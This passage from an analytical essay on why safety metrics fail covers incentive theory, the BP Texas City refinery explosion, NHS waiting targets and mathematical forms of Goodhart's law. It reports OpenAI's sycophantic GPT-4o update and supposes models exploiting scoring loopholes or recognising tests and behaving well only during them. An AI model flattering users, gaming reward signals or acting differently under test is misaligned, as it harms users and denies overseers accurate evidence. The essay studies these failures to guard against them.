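| 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a fixed wage, the engineer gains nothing by favouring either task, so she will split the day evenly if asked. If the employer adds even a small bonus for repairs, every hour she moves from searching to repairing raises her pay and has no downside for her, so she stops searching entirely. The amount of repair work doubles, but the value of the whole job falls from 5 to 0.

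A more accurate count of repairs would not help, because the loss comes from how the engineer spends the hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that paying no bonus is best for jobs of this kind, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. With a bonus, the engineer might work twelve hours instead of ten, but would spend all twelve on repairs, and the value would still be zero.

The collapse to zero depends on strong assumptions. One is that neither task can make up for the lack of the other. If the value were the average of t₁ and t₂, it would be 5 however the engineer split her ten hours, and a bonus that got her to work two more hours would raise it to 6. Another assumption is that she would do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. In the model, she also cares only about pay and effort, which is hard to believe of most people who choose to work in safety.

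Suppose instead that she values each unit of benefit to the employer as much as a unit of her own pay. If she has ten hours to divide and earns a bonus of 0.75 per hour of repairs, she would spend eight hours repairing and two searching, which is worth 4 to the employer. With a bonus of 1.33, she would spend nine hours repairing and one searching, which is worth 3. She never abandons the unmeasured task, but she does less of it as the bonus grows. This slower decline is probably closer to real life, and an employer who sees only the repairs could easily miss it.

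Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out when a bonus helps. It depends on how much unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces. If the measure has no random error and the worker still does some of both tasks, their formula comes to this:

best bonus per measured hour = value of a measured hour − (value of an unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours displaced)

If an extra hour of either task is worth 1 to the employer, the best bonus is:

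- 0 when each extra hour of repairs displaces a full hour of searching;
- 0.5 when it displaces half an hour;
- 1 when it displaces nothing;
- 1.5 when it makes searching so much easier that the engineer does an extra half-hour of it.

The last case is realistic if engineers tend to notice new faults while they have a machine open for repair. A bonus for the measured task then also leads them to do more of the unmeasured one.

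An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should put the most easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A bonus for repairs does much less damage if a different engineer does the searching on a fixed wage. Better quality checks have a similar effect, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often inspect the pieces carefully.

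Their evidence comes mostly from the contracts that firms choose. In American fast food, for example, franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while managers of restaurants that the chain owns typically get no explicit incentive pay. The model can explain this difference, because franchisees have a stake in the restaurant's long-term value and so have a reason not to neglect it to raise this month's sales. Without that stake, a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. The contracts support the idea that employers fear this problem and try to avoid it, but they don't show how much harm follows when employers fail to.

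### The refinery with the improving injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed less than 8 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. It formed a cloud of vapour, which the engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Fifteen people died, all of them contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent system. Another 180 people were injured.

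The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the disaster to decisions at every level of the company. It relies on a distinction between *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as slips, trips and falls, and *process safety*, which concerns preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. A refinery can get better at one while getting worse at the other, because handrails and seat belts don't keep a corroded pipe from failing.

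BP's bonus scheme and managers' performance contracts at Texas City included measures of personal safety but not process safety. The bonus scheme, the Variable Pay Plan, gave cost a weight of 50% and safety a weight of 10%. For 2003 and 2004, its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses, excluding deaths, per 100 full-time workers in a year. Managers' individual performance contracts also affected their pay, and health, safety and environmental measures typically carried less than 20% of the weight in them. The safety measures in the contracts were deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents.

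The refinery did have such measures. A small process safety group tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the share of agreed safety actions that staff had completed. Completing these actions counted towards bonuses until 2003, when BP removed it from the formula. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the group's manager linked the decline to the change in the formula.

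This is about as close as the investigation comes to a test of the multitask model, and the result fits the model. It isn't a clean test, because the refinery was short of money and changed its leaders repeatedly in the same years, and there was no comparable refinery where the bonus had stayed in place. The earlier 95% may also have made the refinery look better than it was, since outside consultants later found that people there tended to tick off safety tasks and then forget the risk behind them.

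By 2004 the refinery's injury rate was improving while its process safety was getting worse. In July, the refinery's managers told BP's visiting head of refining and marketing that the injury rate was the "best ever". Yet material escaped from pipes and vessels 607 times that year, up from 399 in 2002. Three major accidents in 2004 killed three workers, and two of the accidents were failures of process safety.

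Some of this was lost as reports moved up the company. BP's rules required the head of each refinery to report on safety to the group's chief executive every year. In practice the reports went to a vice president's staff, who combined them with those from the other refineries. Managers in the refining and marketing division then compiled a further report for the chief executive. The division's report for 2004 claimed "real advancements" in safety performance but did not mention the three major accidents or the three deaths at Texas City.

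But the executives who oversaw the refinery had other sources of information. In 2002 they had received a study that warned of a possible major accident, after more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years. In February 2005, refinery managers showed two visiting vice presidents the results of a survey of 1,080 employees and told them about the previous year's deaths and the poor record on process safety actions. According to the vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, the executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but, despite the specific written warnings, decided against it because one measure, the personal injury rate, had improved.

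On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". He also praised them for safety efforts that had led a vice president to raise the refinery's bonus scores.

BP also compared its refineries with competitors using figures from a firm called Solomon Associates. The figures did not measure process safety, but they showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, so managers adopted a goal of cutting the spending by 25%. BP treated the high spending as waste, when it partly resulted from equipment in poor repair. Breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns had caused a large part of the recent increase, and Solomon's own figures for 2004 ranked the refinery 79th out of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

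The Telos Group, the consultants who ran the employee survey, described the incentives in terms close to those of the multitask model. Managers watched individual safety closely because it counted for or against them during their own time in the job. They could more easily put off spending on pipes and vessels because the consequences might come later, under someone else. Texas City had had nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager who neglected maintenance had a good chance of leaving before the consequences appeared. By contrast, Holmstrom and Milgrom's franchisee has to live with the state of the restaurant.

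A second inquiry took the same view of the injury rate. On the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance". The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that the panel was not responsible for finding the explosion's root causes, so its finding concerns how BP judged safety across these refineries.

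The panel also warned that years without a process accident can make people complacent. This is one reason the injury rate was so persuasive. Most months pass without an explosion even at a badly run refinery, but minor injuries happen often enough to produce a new figure every month, and managers can see it respond to their efforts.

The evidence that BP misread the injury rate is therefore strong. It is weaker on how much the bonuses contributed, because the Chemical Safety Board also found budget cuts, tired operators, broken instruments and badly placed trailers. The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on the injury rate. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates, which made it less likely to look for the dangers that BP was missing.

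### When people take the measure for the goal

The executives who decided not to intervene judged the Texas City refinery by its injury rate, although the company had expert advice about the limits of that measure. After three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons in a 2004 article. They wrote that measures such as days away from work do not give a good indication of process safety.

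Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied this kind of mistake in *Lost in Translation*, using experiments on managers' decisions. They define surrogation as acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. For instance, a company that wants loyal customers might measure loyalty with a satisfaction survey. A manager who surrogates will treat a higher score as the aim and forget that it is only a rough guide to loyalty. The idea builds on psychology research suggesting that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing.

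Choi and colleagues predicted that surrogation would be most common when a manager's pay depends on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it depends on several measures of the same goal. Their two experiments supported both predictions. The experiments were about business strategy, so applying the results to safety requires a further inference, but they suggest that a bonus can change how people think about a goal as well as how they divide their time.

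The remedy depends on whether people know what the measure leaves out. The engineer in the multitask example knows that she has stopped looking for unknown faults, and she would start again if the employer dropped the bonus. A manager who has come to see the injury rate as safety itself doesn't know that anything is missing. Changing his pay may not be enough, because he will go on reading the same monthly figure in the same way. He also needs to see another measure that can show problems the injury rate misses.

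Using several measures helps only if they cover different things. BP's performance contracts used several measures, as did the experiments that reduced surrogation, but all four of BP's safety measures recorded harm to individual people. They could all look good for years in a refinery with failing pipes. A measure of leaks would have added more information than a fifth measure of injuries.

### The update that users liked

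OpenAI had far more measures than BP when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in the spring of 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the results in unusual detail. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for users' mental health and for people who become emotionally dependent on the model.

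The problem arose in training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate a model's answers, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI also made other changes, including to its use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

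Some invented figures show how this could happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can reply honestly or with flattery. The honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and the flattering one scores 6. On the signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the honest answer scores 4 and the flattering one scores 9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
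|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

At a weight of 20%, training still favours honesty. If some other change has the same effect as raising the weight by another ten percentage points, training starts to favour flattery. A developer who tested each change separately would see nothing wrong.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the thumbs signal was probably too easy to over-optimise. He also thinks OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests. He calls the model's flattery a simple error of training and evaluation, and rejects the suspicion, which he says many respected people in the field share, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep people using it.

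Before release, OpenAI checked the update in several ways, and they carried different amounts of power:

- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination, which means making things up, and for deception, but it had used these more to track progress than to stop a release.
- Offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. They generally looked good.
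- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and use with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had written down the objective without attaching a measure to it, so the model could be sycophantic and still pass every test.

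The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do better in both training and the test. The test could show that users liked the answers, but it gave little independent evidence about whether the answers were good for them.

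The remaining evidence came from the testers, who had not identified sycophancy as the problem. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's account, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the judgement of people who had used the model.

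This is easier to see afterwards. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and notes that new models often behave oddly in ways that are hard to pin down. A company that stopped every launch over a vague doubt might never release anything. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how strong this warning was. Still, a vague doubt is at least a reason to look for a missing test. The testers were unhappy with the model's manner, and OpenAI could have asked them what bothered them about it and measured that before the launch.

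OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI got its outcome measure within three days, from a very large number of users, and could undo its decision. BP had neither advantage, nor would a developer whose released model had helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

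The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to acting on rough measures or testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to improve its other tests and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and publish their known limitations.

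Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. Anyone can read sycophancy scores or an explanation of an update's limits if OpenAI publishes them. The promise to take testers' doubts seriously is harder to verify, because the public may never learn that the company postponed a launch and rarely learns who objected to one that went ahead.

The promised tests would also allow a bad sycophancy score to delay a launch, which was not possible in April 2025. That would give the people who want the launch a reason to improve the score.

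## Why does a measure stop tracking safety once people aim at it?

A team that has to improve a model's sycophancy score can train the model to flatter people less, which is what OpenAI wants. The team can also test 50 slightly different versions and submit the one with the best result, or train the model on questions very similar to those in the test. Each method will probably improve the score, but the last two may do little for the model's users.

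Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but need different remedies. More careful testing, for example, helps when chance has distorted a score, but not when a supplier has seen the test questions.

### Regressional: picking the luckiest model

Choosing the highest score on an imperfect test partly selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a developer wants the safest of 100 candidate versions of a model. The candidates' true safety follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test adds a random error of the same typical size, and the developer picks the candidate with the highest score.

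- Scores vary for two equally large reasons, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41.
- The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.
- Half of the variation in scores comes from true safety, so on average half of the winner's score does too. Its true safety is about 1.8.

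The winner is still much safer than a typical candidate, so the test was worth running. But a developer who assumes the score is accurate will think the model is about twice as far above average as it really is. The overestimate grows from 1.1 points with ten candidates to 2.7 with 10,000.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental of the four effects, because it occurs with every inexact measure. It is also the easiest to correct. A developer who knows how large the errors are can halve each score before comparing it with a threshold. The developer can also test every candidate four times and average the results. The winner then scores about 2.8, and its true score is about 2.2. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between runs. If the questions leave out some kind of flattery, averaging doesn't help, because the omission is the same in all four runs.

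Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck, but taking the best of them increases it. Suppose a model should fail a safety test but passes one time in ten by luck. Over ten independent runs, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Over 20 runs, the chance is 88%.

Allowing repeated tries can make a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose half of all candidate models are unsafe, and that on each try a safe model passes the test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. If each model gets one try, 10% of the models that pass are unsafe. If each gets up to ten independent tries, nearly every safe model passes, but so do 65% of the unsafe ones, and 39% of the models that pass are unsafe. To keep an unsafe model's chance of passing within ten tries at 10%, the developer would need a test that wrongly passes it only about 1% of the time on each try.

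This can happen without anyone cheating. A team that changes something after each failure and resubmits the model may believe it has fixed the problem, and sometimes it will be right. But a head of safety who sees only the final pass can't tell whether the model was fixed or passed by luck, so the team should also report the number of attempts.

### When a few errors are enormous

In a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter. Some tests produce them more often, for example when the scoring program crashes and records full marks, or when a model finds a loophole that earns a top score without doing the task. Suppose one test in 1,000 wrongly adds ten points, on top of the ordinary errors.

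| Candidates tested | Winner's true safety with ordinary errors only | Winner's true safety with rare ten-point errors as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The large error seldom occurs among 100 candidates, but it usually occurs at least once among 1,000. When it does, the developer almost always selects the model whose score it raises, however unsafe that model is. Testing 1,000 candidates therefore leaves the developer, on average, with a less safe model than testing 100.

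A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, then beyond the ten-point errors there are rarer errors of 100 points, and still rarer ones of 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of true safety and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true safety of the chosen model falls back to the average as the developer selects more strictly, which is no better than picking at random. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and there is no upper limit on how safe a model can be, expected true safety rises without limit as selection becomes stricter.

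Kwa and colleagues' result applies to training as well as selection. Developers often penalise a model in training for moving too far from its starting version, using a measure of distance called KL divergence, hoping to keep its behaviour within the range where the scoring procedure is reliable. This may not work when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave exactly as before almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score. These rare outputs can raise its average score without limit while the penalty stays close to zero.

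Kwa and colleagues also examined two small, openly available reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model, then searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores for the chat model's text looked light-tailed, one of the results for random text was ambiguous, and the search found only small gains. These results are mildly reassuring about those two reward models. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably not independent of the goal, and that future scoring procedures could have heavy-tailed errors.

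Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If true safety and error both follow normal distributions, then at high scores each extra point of score brings, on average,

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

extra points of true safety, where *a* is the variance of true safety, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is the covariance between them. For the 100 candidates above, *a* and *b* are both 1 and *c* is 0, which gives one half. As long as true safety varies more than the error does, the fraction stays positive and selecting for the score keeps helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", although the score becomes useless for ranking the very best candidates, whose scores are almost equal while their true safety still differs.

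The fraction can turn negative if errors vary more than true safety and tend to favour unsafe models. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.5/2, so each extra point of score goes with a quarter point less safety. This could happen if the less safe models were the ones that recognised a test and behaved well during it.

A good record on ordinary models is therefore weak evidence that a test will hold up under strict selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for independent errors with thick tails. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, a developer should narrow the candidates no further than about the top half. At 0.99 it can narrow them to the top 14%, and narrowing to the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, the paper's formula would allow a developer with a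 correlation of 0.99 to pick roughly the best in 50 billion. A developer that knows only the correlation can't tell whether its errors have thick tails or are normally distributed.

### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

The relationship between a measure and a goal can also change at values nobody has studied. Sometimes people have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curve, and the error shows only far from the data. In other cases, the processes that produce extreme values differ from those that produce ordinary ones.

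Suppose an oil company compares contractors by how many near misses (accidents that almost happened) they report. Among contractors with between 10 and 40 reports a year, those with fewer reports work more safely. The company then awards its next contract to a firm that reported none. Workers at that firm have probably stopped reporting near misses, which would make it the contractor the company knows least about.

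More data on the usual contractors would not have prevented this mistake, because none of them was at zero. A developer takes the same risk when it relies on a test it has checked only on weaker models. The new model may reach its score in a way the older ones could not.

### Causal: acting on the wrong thing

A measure may track a goal closely until someone tries to improve the measure. For example, gas from a leaking pipe drifts past a sensor, so its readings are a good guide to leaks. If a manager demands lower readings, the engineers can mend the pipe, but they can also put a fan beside the sensor. The fan lowers the readings by reducing how much gas reaches the sensor, while the pipe keeps leaking.

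The link can also break when the measure and the goal share a cause. Suppose models that ask permission before deleting files also cause fewer accidents, because models that check instructions carefully do both. A developer that trains its next model to ask permission will get more requests for permission, but not necessarily more checking. Requests for permission then become a weaker sign that a model is careful.

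Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a measure can stop tracking its goal even when the people using it fully understand the original relationship between the two, because their own actions change that relationship. In their example, someone uses wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but building enough of them in one place changes the wind there.

### Adversarial: someone else wants the score

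In the adversarial case, a person or system with different aims exploits the measure. Suppose a developer tests several suppliers' filters on 1,000 dangerous requests and buys the one that blocks the most. A supplier that learns the test requests can tune a cheap filter to block only those. The more the developer relies on the score, the more likely it is to buy that filter.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtler version, which resembles Campbell's claim about corrupted indicators. The supplier makes several filters and profits most from the ones that are cheapest to run. It notices which features raise the score without blocking more real attacks, and adds them only to its cheap filters. Running cost and score were unrelated before, but now the top-scoring filters tend to be the cheap ones, so the developer's selection favours the filters the supplier wants to sell.

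When a regulator offers a reward for the measure, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a "cobra effect". The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money.

Adversarial errors are worse than random ones because someone is looking for them and will reuse any that work, so large errors that would hardly ever occur by chance can become common.

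### What happens to the parts an objective omits

A partial safety objective is deliberately incomplete. The team responsible for refusals, for instance, isn't asked to prevent theft of the model. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens if an optimiser pursues an incomplete objective for long enough. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot, which can stand for any powerful optimiser, receives a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

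Their first theorem is that if a robot eventually settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that ranks posts for a website's users, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety department. Suppose the department handles refusals, monitoring, security and incident response, and overall safety is the sum of their four levels. Bringing any one of them to level *x* takes *x*² units of resources, and the department has 100 units in total. Management measures only refusals and monitoring.

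| Stage | Refusals and monitoring | Security and incident response | Measured total | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 and 7.1 | 0 and 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first both totals rise, because the department had neglected the two measured protections and had some of its budget left. A manager who compared the measure with overall safety at this stage would find that it worked well. From the midway point on, each gain in the measured total reduces safety elsewhere by more than it adds. The engineer in the multitask model similarly moves her hours to the measured job because of her bonus, but here a goal that leaves something out is enough to cause the shift without one.

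The damage in this example stops at 14.1 because the unmeasured protections can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes, whichever attributes the goal leaves out and whatever route the robot takes:

- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- For any level of overall value one cares to name, the achievable states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse than that level. (The definition of "achievable" here ignores the floors.)

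The second condition holds, for example, if value and cost are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the gain from putting a given amount of resources into an attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows.

An organisation can partly control how far security falls while management is focused on refusals. It can set a minimum security standard that nobody may trade away. The detailed design rules for nuclear plants set such minimums for some of the things that the numerical goals omit. Separate budgets also help, since a refusals team usually can't take engineers from the security team. But the refusals team can still neglect its own unmeasured duties and use up shared resources, such as computing time.

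Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two further remedies. The optimiser could leave every attribute the goal omits unchanged, or the person could revise the goal often enough that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. Revising the goal guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

### Are proxies themselves at fault?

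The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects to simplified metrics because they distort the values of the people who adopt them, a process he calls "value capture". Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that proxies are always bad on balance. When the true goal is too complicated to measure, people may need a proxy to make any decision. Neth therefore asks, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, when *maximising* a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

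Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem unsatisfactory for two reasons. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and with a higher floor, maximising the proxy can leave people better off than they were. Its compactness condition also rules out any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly fail there.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the best achievable state. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to that state. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

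The safety department in the table meets the stronger condition. If security falls to zero, the best the department can do is bring the other three protections to about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, which is less than the 18 it started with. Managers can ask without a formula whether any amount of success on the measured jobs could make up for letting an unmeasured one lapse completely. For the security of a dangerous model, it probably could not.

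The size of the loss also indicates the value of better measurement. The department could have reached 20 points of safety but ended at 14.1, so by Neth's reasoning it should be willing to give up as much as 5.9 points to measure and pursue the whole goal.

These results describe the long run and don't show when pursuing the proxy becomes harmful. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate that point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. In their view, training never produces a model that fully satisfies its formal objective, and that objective never fully captures what the developer intended. They think harmful divergence is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow. That is a judgement about which mathematical case applies,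 and Kwa and colleagues' limited measurements are weak evidence against it.

Neth describes a more relaxed policy of pursuing the best available proxy, stopping if things get worse, and then looking for a better one. OpenAI did roughly this with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after three days of complaints. The policy depends on people noticing the decline, and Neth acknowledges that the effects may be delayed or hard to separate from other causes. It is also little use against a harm that would be catastrophic the first time. A limit set in advance makes more sense for such harms, although it is hard to choose one without knowing where the breaking point is.

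Neth seems right that a proxy stops tracking safety mainly because of how hard people optimize for it and what it leaves out. But Nguyen's complaint matters for the remedy, because Neth's policy needs people who can notice when a proxy has stopped being a good guide. The BP executives who took the injury rate for safety itself were badly placed to notice that.

### Two targets in the English health service

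The English National Health Service (NHS) offers unusually good evidence of what happens in practice. In 2000 the government announced that it would cut the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. The limit then fell to 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the British health economics research body OHE. From 2001 the government also published a rating for each hospital, from zero to three stars. Under this regime, which academics called "targets and terror", managers risked dismissal if their hospital was rated poorly and gained more freedom if it was rated well.

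Scotland had the same kind of health service but did not adopt this regime. Its limit stayed at 12 months until 2003, which was at first stricter than England's, but the Scottish authorities monitored waits only loosely and attached no comparable penalties. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used the change in Scotland from 1997 to 2004 to estimate what would have happened in England without the policy, and credited the rest of England's improvement to the policy. By this method, the policy reduced the number of people waiting more than six months by around 20%, and those waiting a year or more by closer to 60%.

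The comparison is imperfect because spending may have risen faster in England, although Propper and colleagues tried to allow for this. The results also varied among the three data sources, though all showed a fall. The study compared strict targets backed by penalties with weak targets that had none, so it does not show the effect of a target alone.

Hospitals could have met the limit by treating people who were close to it first and leaving everyone else to wait longer. The University of Bristol's research summary *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that shorter waits also fell, which suggests that hospitals did more than reorder the queue. But Propper and colleagues could not tell from their data whether anything else, such as the quality of treatment, got worse.

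Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined the same regime for gaming, which includes "hitting the target and missing the point". Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood reported that response times clustered at eight minutes. Distance and traffic would not produce a cluster exactly at the government's limit. Crews may have hurried to save the last few seconds, or someone may have altered the records; the cluster is consistent with both. A few seconds either side of eight minutes decided whether a call counted as a success, but would rarely matter much to a patient. LSE, where Bevan worked, says that work at the health inspectorate also suggested that hospitals and ambulance services had gamed their ratings.

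Another target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many doctors therefore would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. The target had made the service worse for patients who wanted to plan a visit for the following week.

Targets can also hold back the best performers. A hospital that far exceeds its target gets no reward for staying there, so it may let its performance slip. If the government tries to prevent this by basing next year's target on this year's results, managers have a reason not to do too well. Bevan and Hood found the same dilemma in the Soviet Union, where a wise factory director might exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

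They also explain why a government that sees only good figures can't be sure what it has achieved. Performance may be good throughout, or good only where the government measures it. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or they may have changed the data. Comparing England with Scotland helps show whether the policy caused the reported improvement, but it reveals much less about what happened to patients whom no target covered.

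Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how some ambulance patients who did not need immediate help waited several hours because no target covered them. Reviewers later changed the emergency target to seven minutes and measured the time until the right vehicle arrived, so a service could no longer meet the target by sending whichever vehicle was nearest.

### Why one target worked better than the other

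The government applied the same system of ratings and penalties to hospitals and ambulance services, so the strength of the pressure doesn't explain why the evidence is better for waiting times. A more likely explanation is that ambulance response times are easier to improve on paper without improving the service. A hospital can hide some of its longest waits, but to remove more than half of them it mostly has to treat the patients. An ambulance service can make a crew that arrived ten seconds late appear on time by changing a record.

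The two measures also relate differently to their goals. A year-long wait for an operation is itself something patients want to avoid, so cutting it does some good even if nothing else improves. An eight-minute response matters mainly because it may help someone survive, and it can do that only if the right crew arrives and knows what to do.

Another possibility, which Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) raise in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, is that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve. Staff who share the aim have less reason to game the measure. Two cases from one health service aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and people still disagree about whether the targets did more good than harm. In a *BMJ* debate, Bevan (2009) argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets had really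 improved care, while James Gubb argued that they had distracted from underlying problems that mattered to patients. Both could be right, because the studies that found shorter waits did not measure what hospitals might have neglected.

Before setting a target, an organisation should work out the easiest way for a team to reach it and ask whether it would be satisfied if the team did that. Suppose an AI developer sets a target for the share of known security flaws that outside testers can still exploit after 30 days. The easiest way to lower that share is often to fix the flaws. If the target is instead a refusal rate on 1,000 fixed requests, the easiest way to reach it is to train the model on very similar requests. That refusal rate would be a poor basis for bonuses, but it can still help the developer compare a handful of models whose teams have never seen the requests.

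## What goes wrong between the parts when every part meets its target?

Even a well-chosen measure that nobody games covers only one team's job. Imagine a laboratory that stores dangerous microbes and splits responsibility for safety between two teams. The fire team has to make every door unlock when the alarm sounds. The security team has to stop anyone from opening a door without a pass. Each team tests the doors every month, and both report a success rate of 100%. Then somebody burns toast in the staff kitchen, the alarm sounds, and for ten minutes anyone can walk into the room where the microbes are stored.

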